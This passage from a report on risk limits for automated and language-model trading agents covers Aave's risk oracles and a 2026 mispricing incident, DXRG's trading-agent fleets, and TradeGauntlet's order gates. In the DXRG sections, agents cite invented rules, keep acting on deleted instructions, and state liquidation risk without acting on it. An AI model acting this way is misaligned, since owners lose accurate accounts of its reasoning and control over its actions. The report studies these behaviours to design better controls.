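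If an attacker took over both the agent and the policy engine for three days, the contract would limit the loss to $15,000, assuming its cap covered any 24-hour period and every asset in the account. Without the cap, the attacker could take the whole $100,000. A lower contract cap would reduce the loss further, but the firm would more often need to change it or pay from another account.

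## Aave: from risk recommendations to automatic parameter changes

A payment cap can stay the same for months, but a lender has to adjust its limits as markets move. Aave, the largest lending protocol on public blockchains, pools its users' deposits and lends them to people and programs that put up collateral. Contracts enforce the terms of each loan. Coinbase and Circle let an agent read its limits but not change them, whereas Aave gave software the power to change limits automatically.

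### The limits on a loan

Four parameters do most of the work:

- The *loan-to-value ratio* is the most that a user can borrow, as a share of the collateral's value.
- The *liquidation threshold* is the share at which others may liquidate the loan.
- The *supply cap* limits how much of a token Aave will accept in total.
- The *borrow cap* limits how much of it users can borrow in total.

Aave's contracts refuse a loan or a deposit that would break these limits. They cannot refuse a fall in prices, so the liquidation threshold relies on a reward instead. Once a loan crosses it, any trader can repay part of the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus. The test is the loan's health factor, which must stay at 1 or above:

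health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold ÷ debt

The gap between the two ratios is the borrower's safety margin. *Narrowing price cushions leave Bitcoin loans vulnerable to 4.7% price dips* (Wright, 2026) reports a proposal to raise the loan-to-value ratio to 81 per cent for two tokens that track Bitcoin. That would cut the margin on a maximum loan from 6.4 to 4.7 per cent. These figures imply a liquidation threshold of about 85 per cent. Someone who borrowed $8,100 against $10,000 of Bitcoin would start with a health factor of 1.05, and a 4.7 per cent fall in price would expose the loan to liquidation.

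### Advice that waited for a vote

In the older process, every parameter change needed a vote. Holders of Aave's token, who govern the protocol, paid specialist firms to monitor loans, run simulations and recommend changes. According to Boardroom, which covered Aave's governance in 2023, a proposal had to pass through forum discussions and off-chain votes. A contract then changed the parameter only after a binding vote on the blockchain. Until then, the recommendation was an advisory control.

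Three proposals from 2023, all about the token CRV, show how long the steps took:

| Step | Proposal | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From position data to written proposal | Gauntlet's freeze, June | 1 day |
| From written advice to off-chain vote | Chaos Labs' cut, June | 5 days |
| From binding proposal to start of voting | Gauntlet's freeze, August | 1 day |
| Binding vote | Gauntlet's freeze, August | 2 days 16 hours |
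| From end of voting to execution | Gauntlet's freeze, August | 1 day |

Gauntlet and Chaos Labs were two of the paid advisers. The Chaos Labs cut took 18 days in all, because the off-chain vote and the preparation of the binding proposal also took time.

Aave had already lost money on CRV, the token of the cryptocurrency exchange Curve. In November 2022 a trader borrowed about 92 million CRV to bet that its price would fall. The bet failed, and liquidations did not recover the whole loan. Llama and Gauntlet's *Repay excess debt in CRV market for Aave V2 ETH* (2022) put the shortfall at about $1.6 million. That month Gauntlet proposed freezing CRV, which would have stopped new deposits and loans of the token.

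By June 2023 the danger came instead from Curve's founder, Michael Egorov, who had borrowed about $63 million in a dollar-pegged token against $190 million of CRV, according to *Risk Parameter Updates for AAVE V2 Ethereum* by Lei, Fu and colleagues (2023). They proposed, on Gauntlet's behalf, to freeze CRV and cut its loan-to-value ratio to zero. Voters unanimously rejected the proposal on 18 June, The Block reported in *Aave community rejects Gauntlet’s proposal to freeze CRV tokens on V2* (2023).

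After the vote failed, Gauntlet (2023) explained its reasoning further with an example. If CRV fell by 16 per cent, Egorov could restore a health factor of 1.6 either by repaying $7.7 million or by depositing another 41 million CRV. Aave's formula treated these as equivalent, but depositing more CRV would make the loan depend even more on a token that was hard to sell. In Gauntlet's simulations, the market could absorb only about $6 million of liquidations, less than a tenth of the debt, while the price was falling. The liquidation threshold would still have applied, but liquidators might have found no buyers for the collateral.

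One objection was that a freeze would prevent Egorov from adding collateral in a crisis. Gauntlet replied that this was the purpose, since he would have to repay or use a different token as collateral.

Voters accepted a milder proposal from Chaos Labs (2023), which lowered both of CRV's ratios by three percentage points. Chaos Labs expected this to trigger the liquidation of two accounts, worth about $3 in total. Gauntlet objected that such a small cut would not meaningfully reduce Aave's exposure.

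Then thieves exploited a flaw in Vyper, the programming language used for some of Curve's contracts. Gauntlet proposed the freeze again, and this time nobody voted against it. *Gauntlet Recommendation to Freeze CRV on Aave v2 Ethereum* (Lei, Fu and colleagues, 2023) records that the freeze was executed on 19 August, 66 days after the June proposal. Gauntlet later reported that a large majority of the risky CRV positions had left Aave, so the voters' earlier refusal may have caused no losses, but it left Aave exposed to the loan for two more months.

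Disagreement took up most of those 66 days. Once voters wanted the August proposal, it went from publication to execution in less than five days. Faster software would not have settled whether a freeze was too drastic, and Aave still decides such questions by vote. In November 2026 the risk firm LlamaRisk proposed freezing three tokens, according to EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026), and the founder of one token's issuer asked for a separate vote on that token.

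### Risk stewards and risk oracles

Routine changes were better suited to automation. A *risk steward* is a contract that lets an approved party change certain parameters, within fixed limits, without a vote. At first people operated the stewards by hand. Chaos Labs identified a cap that needed changing, ran a simulation, published its reasons and prepared the transaction. A second firm, BGD Labs, checked the transaction before it took effect. Together they could double a cap every three days or cut it to any level.

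This was quicker than voting but still laborious. Chaos Labs' *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Activation* (2025) counted 178 manual cap updates between October 2024 and early 2025 and proposed automating them. Chaos Labs' software would publish new caps through a *risk oracle*, a service that supplies recommended settings instead of prices, and a contract would apply them. A cap would become eligible for an increase when deposits or loans had stayed close to it for a full day. The contract would allow an increase of at most 30 per cent every three days. Token holders backed the plan in an off-chain vote in February 2025. Chaos Labs' *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* kept markets smaller than $5 million under manual control because they were more volatile and sometimes needed bigger changes.

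Suppose a token has a supply cap of 100,000 and the software calculates that 200,000 would be safe. The contract will accept 130,000 at first, 169,000 three days later and 219,700 three days after that, so the cap can pass 200,000 on the third update. If the calculation is wrong, people have six days to notice before the cap has doubled. The limit slows the effect of a mistake but doesn't set a maximum for the cap. Ten consecutive increases, which take 27 days, would multiply the cap by almost 14.

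Aave extended the method to interest rates and price caps through contracts that it calls risk agents. These contracts are not language models, and they apply the results of outside calculations. *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* capped changes to one interest-rate setting at 1.5 or 2 percentage points every eight hours, depending on the token. It also activated a new agent for price caps on 14 tokens, and that agent's first update caused the losses of March 2026.

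### A price cap below the price

One of those tokens, wstETH, represents ether that its owners have committed to helping run Ethereum in return for rewards. As the rewards build up, each wstETH is worth slowly more of a related token, stETH. An attacker who could inflate this exchange rate could borrow against value that did not exist, so Aave limits how fast the rate can rise:

highest accepted rate = reference rate + growth allowance × time since the reference date

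If the actual rate is higher, Aave uses the highest accepted rate instead. The new agent's job was to keep the reference rate and its date up to date. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) gives the figures for its first update, on 10 March:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Reference rate already in the contract | 1.1572 |
| Rate seven days earlier, which the agent was meant to store | 1.2282 |
| Increase needed | 6.1 per cent |
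| Increase allowed | 3 per cent every three days |
| Reference rate after the update | 1.1919 |
| Highest accepted rate, with seven days' growth added | 1.1939 |
| Actual rate, implied by the size of the error | about 1.229 |

The 3 per cent limit applied to the reference rate but not to its date, so the update set the date to seven days earlier but moved the rate only part of the way to its value on that date. Aave's formula then used 1.1919 as the rate from a week earlier, added a week's growth and produced a ceiling 2.85 per cent below what wstETH was worth.

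Every number in the update was within its limit. The limit restricted how much one setting could change, but borrowers were exposed to the price the formula produced, and a 3 per cent rise in the setting caused a 2.85 per cent fall in that price. Without any limit, the ceiling would have been about 1.230, just above the actual rate, and nobody would have lost money. Chaos Labs had tightened the limit from 5 per cent to 3 before launch, and at 5 per cent the price would have fallen by only about 1 per cent. Rejecting the whole update would also have been safe, because the old ceiling, though higher than it needed to be, was still above the actual rate.

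Many borrowers had used wstETH as collateral to borrow ether in a mode that allows larger loans between tokens with closely linked prices. Any of these loans with a health factor below 1.0288 could now be liquidated. Liquidators carried out 47 liquidations in about two minutes, according to LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026). They repaid about $26.6 million of debt and took 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. LlamaRisk put the borrowers' losses at $1.03 million. About three-quarters came from Aave undervaluing the collateral, and the rest from bonuses that the liquidators should not have earned.

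Aave had no unpaid loans because the losses fell entirely on its customers. TokenLogic's *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed that Aave's treasury refund them in full, about 512 ether. Recoveries, including part of one trader's profits, reduced the expected net cost to about 317 ether. One forum member supported the refund but wanted the firm responsible to repay the treasury, arguing that the firm would otherwise have little financial reason to test its work. The proposal to cover the CRV shortfall in 2022 offered some precedent, since it drew on a refund from Gauntlet.

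### Whether a person would have caught it

The update was submitted and executed in one block, a matter of seconds, with no manual review, according to Rekt's *Aave*. LlamaRisk noticed the liquidations within minutes, but by then they were probably over. At 13:13 UTC, almost an hour and a half after the faulty update, Chaos Labs confirmed that it had paused its price-cap updates. The correct price returned at 15:54. By then, an emergency change had cut the wstETH borrow cap to one token in each affected market to prevent further exposure.

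Chaos Labs first described the incident as a configuration problem rather than a design flaw. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a reply on the same forum page, traced it to Chaos Labs' software, which had not accounted for a fixed and publicly known limit. A trial run on a copy of the blockchain or a simple check that the new ceiling was above the current rate would have exposed the mistake. Chaos Labs then accepted responsibility for the update and said it was adding such a check to its own software.

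LlamaRisk stood to gain from the argument, since it was asking for the power to co-sign changes. Its technical point is still sound and applies to any contract that limits an agent's actions. Before giving software authority over a parameter, the owner should work out what would happen if the software made the most extreme change the limits permit. In this case, the owner would have had to consider the rate and the date together.

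Manual control had not worked well for this parameter either. Nobody had updated the reference rate for more than a year, so the agent needed a large change. LlamaRisk's *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* had supported automation partly because stale settings leave more room for price manipulation. A reviewer might have noticed that 1.1919 was not last week's rate, but might equally have signed the first update because its 3 per cent increase was within the 3 per cent limit.

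A waiting period would have been more dependable than a quick signature. The exchange rate of wstETH rises by less than 0.1 per cent a week, so delaying the update by a day would have made very little difference to the rate, and LlamaRisk or an automatic test could have used the time to calculate the resulting price. A day may be too long for changes to interest rates and emergency cuts to caps, which may be needed within hours.

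A slower pace does not help if outsiders cannot tell what the software is supposed to do. In February 2026, when borrowers had taken much of the available ether, the interest-rate agent lowered a rate setting that it should have raised under its published method. LlamaRisk reported that the setting stayed below its stated minimum for more than 125 hours. LlamaRisk could see the values on the blockchain but not the code that produced them.

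Chaos Labs left Aave in April, and its risk oracles published nothing after 8 April. Aave returned to manual changes, which now need signatures from both LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, the protocol's main developer (LlamaRisk, *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management*, 2026). A second party again reviews each change, but the process takes longer. In its departure statement, Chaos Labs counted hundreds of parameter updates a month across more than 250 markets. Signers facing that volume could start approving changes out of habit, as Citigroup's traders did with their warnings.

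LlamaRisk has since proposed a new automatic system, starting with tokens that behave like bonds. Its proposal, *Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE*, would put the settings, inputs and resulting changes on the blockchain, where anyone could check them. It would also limit how far a single update can lower the price Aave uses, but not how far it can raise it, because only a fall can push borrowers into liquidation. The main back-test used a maximum fall of 0.1 percentage points per update. A similar limit on wstETH would have prevented most of the March liquidations, though Chaos Labs warned that a price cap must sometimes sit below the reported rate to reject a manipulated rate.

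The proposed system would still publish and apply each change in a single transaction. Outsiders could check a value for errors more easily than in March, but only after it took effect.

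## Two fleets of trading agents: enforced limits against written instructions

DXRG, a company that builds experimental trading systems on blockchains, has run two fleets of trading agents that have both enforced limits and written instructions. A language model chooses the trades in both fleets, whereas Aave's risk agents applied the results of fixed calculations. The first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, traded real ether for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second, DXAP, started in June 2026 and trades mostly on paper accounts, which use live prices but simulated money.

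DXRG's own staff wrote the main accounts of both fleets. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes Terminal Pro. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), by the same authors, adds results from Terminal Pro and covers DXAP up to August. The authors attribute most of what went well or badly to the software around the model, which DXRG builds, so they have an interest in that conclusion. They also report that neither fleet showed any skill at picking trades, and that they have retracted three earlier findings. Anyone can check Terminal Pro's trades on the public blockchain, but DXRG does not release DXAP's raw records.

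The best evidence of cause and effect comes from before Terminal Pro's launch, when DXRG tested different prompts on the same recorded situations. During the live run, DXRG kept the prompt and software fixed while users chose their own settings, so the live findings about profits and herding are observational. Users who chose different settings may also have differed in other ways. Nearly all of DXAP's findings are observational too.

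### What a Terminal Pro agent could not do

Each Terminal Pro user put ether into a vault, a blockchain contract that held the money for one agent. Soon after launch, DXRG announced that more than 1,500 traders had deposited $6.1 million, and the fleet grew to 3,505 vaults. The agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens that people buy mainly to speculate, and paid a fee of 2.3 per cent on every trade. Every agent used the same Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. About every five minutes, the model received a new prompt and had to buy, sell or record an observation. Users could pause an agent or withdraw unspent ether, but could not choose individual trades.

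Some of the controls could stop a trade, while others only changed what the model read:

| Control | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Maximum trade size, from 5 to 100 per cent of the vault's available ether | Enforced |
| Maximum slippage (the gap between the expected and actual price), from 0.1 to 50 per cent | Enforced |
| List of permitted tokens | Enforced |
| Cap on purchases of a new token in its first 50 minutes | Enforced |
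| Agent's key, which could swap tokens but not withdraw money or change settings | Enforced |
| Five sliders, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification | Prompt instruction |
| The user's strategy, in the user's own words | Prompt instruction |
| Waiting periods before trading the same token again | Prompt instruction |

A user could easily confuse the trade-size slider with the maximum trade size. Agents spent about 2 per cent of their available ether on a trade at the slider's lowest setting and about 95 per cent at its highest. But only the maximum guaranteed a limit on trade size, and it had no effect if the user set it to 100 per cent.

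Even a tight maximum limited each trade separately. With a cap of 10 per cent, an agent that bought a different token every five minutes could spend more than half its ether in seven purchases over about half an hour.

The restricted key worked much like a smart account's session key, so an agent that went wrong could trade badly but could not send the money elsewhere. DXRG's own servers ran many of the other checks, including those on balances and position limits, so owners still had to trust the company. The owner's key was more powerful than the agent's. An audit published by skills.sh describes an add-on for AI assistants. The add-on used a private key to change a vault's settings and strategies and to withdraw its ether. An owner who installed it would have given the assistant the powers that the vault did not allow its trading agent.

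### Invented rules and misread numbers

DXRG revised the prompt 24 times in the three weeks before launch. In early tests, 57 per cent of decisions to sell cited a rule that did not exist, such as "Rule A" or "Hierarchy rule #2". DXRG removed wording that sounded like law and added instructions that earlier decisions were not precedents and that the model must not invent rules or thresholds. The share fell to 3 per cent. Both figures come from a second language model that classified samples of the agents' written reasoning, so they depend on how accurately it did so.

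The improvement was smaller in live trading. The later paper reports invented reasoning in 13.3 per cent of trades early in the run and 6.1 per cent three weeks later. Among decisions not to trade, the rate stayed between 41 and 54 per cent. The new wording had therefore not removed the problem, but these figures do not show that it quadrupled at launch, because they cover different decisions from the earlier tests. The enforced limits could not help, because they allow the sale of a permitted token even when the reason for it is invented.

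To slow the agents down, DXRG instructed them to only observe on a minimum share of turns, with a different figure for each setting of the activity slider. It meant these figures as loose guidance, but the model treated them as targets. Agents at the highest setting, 5, then traded less often (8.3 per cent of turns) than agents at setting 3 (10.7 per cent) or setting 4 (12.9 per cent). DXRG restored the right order by replacing the numbers with comparative descriptions of the settings.

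The phrase "allocate up to 33%" failed in a similar way. Some agents tried to hold exactly a third in each token and traded every few minutes to restore that balance, paying the fee each time. A policy engine would treat 33% as a ceiling and act only when a trade exceeded it, but an agent that reads the same figure in a prompt can also take it as a suggestion.

An instruction's position mattered as much as its wording. When the sentence about the 2.3 per cent fee was in the eighth paragraph, the model cited the fee in 3 per cent of its reasoning. When DXRG moved the same sentence to the first paragraph, the figure rose to 74 per cent. But agents that paid too much attention to the fee passed up trades that their owners' settings called for.

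After these repairs, the written controls steered the fleet, with all five sliders moving live behaviour in the intended direction. Agents at the highest activity setting traded six times as often as those at the lowest. In DXAP, when users named a leverage level in their strategy, the agents' actual leverage followed it closely. Written instructions can therefore work well on average, which is often what an owner wants from a preference, but a risk limit also has to hold in unusual cases.

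Some Terminal Pro users gave conflicting instructions, choosing the lowest activity setting but insisting in their written strategy that the agent trade. Their agents traded on 3.95 per cent of turns, compared with 1.51 per cent without such text. In DXAP, strategy text often overrode the frequency slider altogether. Barton and colleagues point out that users understood the sliders as commitments, although the software did not enforce them.

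Agents could also keep following deleted instructions. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later. Deleting text from the settings may not remove it from the agent's memory, whereas a policy engine stops applying a rule as soon as someone removes it.

Stronger models may follow written rules more reliably than the Qwen models that ran most of both fleets. In June 2026 DXRG compared Claude Fable 5 with two newer Qwen models on 416 recorded trading situations and found no clear difference in decision quality. When it gave them the same situation several times and required a trade, Claude changed its choice in 35 per cent of cases and the Qwen models in 90 to 95 per cent. The comparison did not measure whether the models obeyed risk rules, but this variation is a reason not to trust a prompt that has worked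 only once.

### What the 99.9 per cent settlement figure leaves out

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9 per cent of Terminal Pro's valid transactions settled. The count of valid transactions excludes model outputs that DXRG's software could not read, trades that the policy engine refused, and trades that DXRG did not submit to the blockchain.

If agents propose 1,000 trades, the engine refuses 200, and 799 of the other 800 settle, the settlement rate is 99.9 per cent even though a fifth of the proposals failed. The paper does not give the real number of refusals, which would be more useful for assessing the limits because it would show how often the model proposed trades that exceeded them. DXRG is also the only source for the settlement figure.

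The same paper has a second 99.9 per cent figure, from an internal test of whether models could construct a correct swap. Newer models raised the success rate from 87 to 96 per cent, and DXRG's checks and prompt changes raised it to 99.9. Both 99.9 per cent figures measure whether trades went through as intended, not whether they were good trades.

### Losses within the limits

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. At the peak, agents made 441 purchases in a minute. The agents could not communicate, but they all read the same market data. Each purchase added to the trading volume and the price rise that later agents saw in that data. Their shared model and prompt probably made them more likely to react alike, though Barton and colleagues did not isolate a cause.

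Each purchase could pass every check because FEET was on the list of permitted tokens, the trade-size limit applied to one vault at a time, and the slippage limit compared an order with the current price, however far that price had risen in the past hour. None of the enforced limits in the paper covers the fleet's combined buying.

Agents also sold together, with at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes on 3,878 occasions. The largest of these episodes involved 438 sales, typically less than ten seconds apart. Human memecoin traders also crowd into and out of tokens, and without a matched human group, the paper cannot show whether the agents were worse. The agents seldom all traded in the same direction, since 92.9 per cent of trades happened in a five-minute period when other agents were trading the same token in the opposite direction.

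Only 16.2 per cent of vaults ended in profit. The median return was 0.492, which implies that a typical vault kept about half its money. Users as a group withdrew 92 per cent of the ether they had deposited, so a minority of vaults must have done much better. None of the enforced limits prevented a vault from losing money slowly. A vault that bought and sold with its whole balance 15 times would have lost half its money to fees alone.

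Users who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, ended in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. The later paper gives the same figure but compares these users with the median. Among 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy settings but never the chat, 41 per cent made money. These owners may have known more about trading. The finding supports giving clear instructions but does not show how much profit they add.

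### The same leverage in calm and volatile markets

DXAP agents trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and have no expiry date. The trader puts up part of a position's value as collateral. At five times leverage, $1,000 of collateral supports a position with a notional value of $5,000, so a 20 per cent price move against the trader uses it up. The exchange liquidates the position shortly before that point.

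The same leverage is therefore more dangerous when prices move more. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had varied from hour to hour over the previous day:

| Volatility group | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Share liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5× | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5× | 2.2% | −0.34% |
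| 3 | 0.70% | 5× | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5× | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5× | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 6 (most volatile) | 1.75% | 5× | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Median leverage was 5× in every group, although the most volatile assets moved almost six times as much as the least volatile. Agents also tended to open slightly larger positions in the more volatile assets. The 205 positions that ended in liquidation were 3.2 per cent of all positions but accounted for 74 per cent of gross losses.

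A flat cap of 5× would have left the typical position unchanged. A better rule would lower the permitted leverage as volatility rises. If 5× is acceptable for an asset of mid-range volatility, with a typical hourly move of 0.82 per cent, the equivalent for the most volatile group is about 2.3×. A policy engine could calculate this limit for each order from recent prices. Barton and colleagues propose building such a rule into the trading tool but have not reported testing it.

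Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed price momentum and had the trading-frequency slider at its highest setting. These agents held roughly 11 per cent of the positions, and about 18 per cent of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4 per cent for all other agents. None of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequency settings was liquidated. This pattern is strong enough to justify a warning or a lower leverage cap when a user chooses that combination, although it does not prove that a lower setting would have prevented the same agents' liquidations.

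The information displayed to agents affected their choices even when it contained no instruction. Each DXAP agent got a short list of the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three most traded assets. Agents picked the third-ranked gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Because these two assets differed little apart from the display, this is the clearest causal result from the live fleets. A dashboard can steer agents' trades towards whatever it displays prominently, so its designer has to treat the layout as part of the risk controls.

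Most of these results come from paper accounts, and the simulated conditions were easier than on the real exchange. Trades executed at the live price with no slippage, and the simulator left out the funding payments that holders of perpetual futures regularly pay or receive. It also allowed losses about twice as large as the real exchange would have before liquidation. With real money, liquidations would probably have happened sooner and more often.

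### Agents that stated their liquidation distance

DXRG tried to correct the agents' position sizes through the prompt, which required them to calculate and state the *liquidation distance*, the price move that would trigger liquidation, before opening a position. Agents did so for 45 per cent of new positions but still chose the same sizes. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8 per cent ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2 per cent of the rest.

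DXRG did not choose at random which positions came with a statement of the distance, so we can't conclude that stating it causes liquidation. Agents with aggressive strategies may have been more likely to write such a statement, and Barton and colleagues read it as a sign of aggressive intent.

The high-frequency momentum agents show how large this effect could be. The paper does not report how often they stated the distance. But suppose that they always did, and that the statement made no difference to anyone's risk. Applying the fleet's overall figures gives this result:

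| Positions | Number | Liquidations | Share liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance stated, high-frequency momentum agents | 704 | 128 | 18% |
| Distance stated, other agents | 2,176 | 29 | 1.4% |
| All with distance stated | 2,880 | 157 | 5.5% |
| Distance not stated | 3,520 | 48 | 1.4% |

The last two lines come close to the real figures of 5.8 and 1.2 per cent, even though the statement has no effect in this example. A proper test would impose the requirement on a random half of the agents and compare the two halves.

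The unchanged position sizes are more informative. An owner who reads "liquidation is 8 per cent away" in an agent's log might assume that the agent has accounted for the risk, but calculating that distance did not lead to smaller positions. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap between what agents say and what they decide. Placebo feedback could make a trading agent sound more aware of risk, and false audit findings could make it more cautious than the evidence justified.

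### An automatic stop and target

Refusing orders cannot protect a position that is already open. A *stop* closes the position after a set loss, and a *target* closes it after a set gain. DXRG studied a bracket that combined a stop at 2 per cent with a target at 4 per cent. The trading tool would attach the bracket when the agent opened a position.

The bracket improved the result by an average of 39.0 basis points (0.39%) per position, with an interval from 21.3 to 56.5 basis points. The average gain was worth about $20 on a $5,000 position. The estimate comes from a paired comparison of each position's result under the bracket with the result the agent actually got, not from a live trial with randomly assigned agents. Positions opened on the same day share the same market, so Barton and colleagues treated days, rather than single positions, as independent when calculating the interval.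 Treating single positions as independent would have made the interval about two and a half times too narrow.

Most of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. The bracket raised their results by an average of 717 basis points, which accounts for about 23 of the 39 basis points averaged over all 6,400 positions. The rest came from ordinary positions, where agents often failed to keep their profits. More than 40 per cent of all positions were at least 3 per cent ahead at some point in the first 24 hours, and almost half of those closed at a loss.

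The bracket did not make the fleet profitable. DXRG compared 16 exit rules, and positions still lost an average of 9.5 basis points under the best one. The real benefit might also be smaller than estimated, because a stop can execute at a much worse price in a fast market, and the paper-trading accounts did not include slippage.

A fault in the live system also left many positions without protection. The system placed protective orders separately, after the agent had opened a position. In one 48-hour period, some of these orders exceeded a quota and the system did not retry them, so 24 of 35 new positions had no protection. If the failures were random, the average benefit in that period would have fallen from 39 basis points to about 12.

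Such a fault is easy to miss. In another DXRG test, 14.9 per cent of tool calls failed although the system reported delivering them successfully. An agent or owner who saw only the delivery report could believe that a stop was in place when it was not. Barton and colleagues recommend a single operation that opens the position only if it also sets the protection. Citigroup's linked orders of 2018 needed the same all-or-nothing treatment.

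### Screening orders before they go out

DXRG also tried to spot dangerous orders in advance. It gave a small language model the text the trading agent had read and the order the agent had written, then used the small model's internal activity to predict liquidation. It compared this method with a simpler one based on 25 measurable features of the situation.

Each screen could flag 10 per cent of the orders, or about 639:

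| Screen | Liquidations caught, out of 205 | Flagged orders that did not end in liquidation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | About 20 | About 619 |
| Measurable features | 57 | 582 |
| Small language model | 71 | 568 |

The language model caught 14 more liquidations than the simple screen with the same number of flags, an improvement of about a quarter, but it still missed 134. The simple screen accounted for most of the improvement over chance, and the reasons for its flags would be easier to explain to an owner. Barton and colleagues call the result provisional.

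The screen added information only after it had read the order. With only the text about the market and the account, the small model did no better than the simpler features. The screen therefore cannot serve as an early warning of dangerous conditions, but it could run after the agent proposes an order and before the order reaches the exchange.

It raises eight false alarms for every liquidation it catches, which makes it too inaccurate for a hard block in most settings. For DXAP, blocking those orders might have cost little because the fleet lost money on average, but that is a reason to trade less overall. It would be better to cut the leverage of flagged orders automatically, or to send only the unusually large ones to an approval step, since a person could not review all 639 carefully.

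### Five limits outside the prompt

Evidence from outside DXRG is thinner. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, built an agent called Raven-Agent for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A language model can supply the probabilities, but ordinary code decides how much to bet and enforces five limits:

- a cap on the notional value of each trade
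- a cap on the total value of open positions
- a cap on contracts that depend on the same event
- a stop that closes a position after a set loss
- a halt on new positions when the account has fallen too far from its peak

The cap on each event is a useful addition to the usual limits. Without it, an agent could stay within the cap on each trade and still put most of its money on several contracts about the price of oil in the same month.

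Wang and colleagues tested the design by replaying recorded forecasts. Betting $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7 per cent. The agent's filters and limits left 42 trades, and betting $10 on each of those lost 4.7 per cent. When code also set the size of each bet, the same 42 trades gained 15.9 per cent (interval 3.8 to 30.0).

The replay provides little evidence about the five limits. The filters also removed forecasts with stale data or low confidence, which may explain the smaller loss, and the intervals for the first two results overlap heavily. The gain appeared when the bet sizes changed. The replay held positions until the event was decided or the test ended, so it never used the stop. It also did not include a version where the model received the limits as prompt instructions.

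### A claim about ignored instructions

Wang and colleagues support their design by claiming that prompt-level risk guidance was "frequently ignored" in the *Prediction Arena* experiment by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026). That would be direct evidence about how well instructions control risk, but the original paper does not report it.

Zhang and colleagues gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market, for 57 days. The software limited each model to putting 15 per cent of its account into any one market, and rejected trades the model could not afford. The prompt advised the models on position sizes and portfolio risk, and encouraged them to trade only when they expected a profit. The researchers recorded the models' full reasoning but did not report how often the models followed this advice.

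The paper describes some risky behaviour, including one model's loss of $927.64 on a single market and several models' large bets in areas where they had done little trading. But their instructions were to size positions by conviction, timing, risk and available capital, so an overconfident model that bets heavily may be following them faithfully. The models may well have ignored their guidance, but the published results aren't enough to establish that.

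The experiment is better evidence of the risks that an enforced cap does not limit. All six models lost between 16.0 and 30.8 per cent on Kalshi. With a cap of 15 per cent per market, seven markets are enough to use the whole account, and the cap applies regardless of whether they are likely to lose together. Most of the settled bets were about the weather. On 11 February, one account fell by 9 per cent in just over five hours when several related positions lost value at the same time. A cap on related bets, like Raven-Agent's, might have reduced that loss.

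Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the cap could block good trades. Their example is an event with a 90 per cent chance of happening and a contract price of 60 cents. The Kelly criterion, a standard formula for the bet that maximises long-run growth, gives:

(0.90 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 75 per cent of the account

Raven-Agent bets a quarter of the Kelly amount to allow for errors in the forecast. That would be 18.75 per cent, which the 15 per cent cap would still block. If the model's 90 per cent estimate is right, the cap costs the agent's owner some profit. But the six models were right on only 15 to 52 per cent of the positions they held to the end, so caution was the better choice in this experiment.

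### Where designers now put their rules

Several recent trading systems do not let the model make the final decision on risk. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a system that can rewrite some of its own prompts but not its risk rules, which are in code. The rules run first, and a model acting as risk manager then sees only the plans that pass. It can reject or shrink a plan but cannot restore one that the code has blocked, so it can only make the system stricter. If the model fails to respond properly, the system rejects the plan.

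The same system has a circuit breaker that cancels pending purchases and sells its holdings after a 3 per cent loss in a day. The breaker contains no language model. It runs every 30 minutes, with extra checks in the morning, so a sudden fall between checks could take the loss well past 3 per cent.

Restricting the type of trade can give a firmer guarantee. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined open-source agents that trade options, contracts that give their buyer the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. One of these agents can open a position only by buying an option, and code caps how much it can spend. An option's buyer can lose at most the purchase price, so the maximum loss is known before the trade and does not depend on a stop working in time.

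In a survey of research on trading agents, Xia and colleagues found that papers often mention position limits and kill switches but rarely specify them well enough for others to reproduce. The fleets and prediction-market projects also do not directly compare how the same agents behave when given one risk rule first as an instruction and then as an enforced limit. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) comes closer to this comparison, using written reminders and order checks in a simulated market.

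## TradeGauntlet: what order checks prevent and what they cost

*TradeGauntlet* is a market simulator that four independent researchers released in November 2026. They tested two language models in the same simulated markets under different order checks, with and without a written reminder, and measured misconduct and lost trades.

Customers of ordinary brokers now face the same choice of controls. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, an AI agent can place and cancel share orders without the customer confirming each one. The agent can also request a simulation that returns warnings about an order, but it places the order through a separate tool. The warnings therefore help only if the agent requests the simulation and acts on them.

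### Two models, two tasks and three levels of checking

In TradeGauntlet, a *gate* checks an order before it reaches the market and may refuse it, so it works as a policy engine. A *detector* examines orders afterwards and raises an alert when they match a suspicious pattern, so it is an advisory control.

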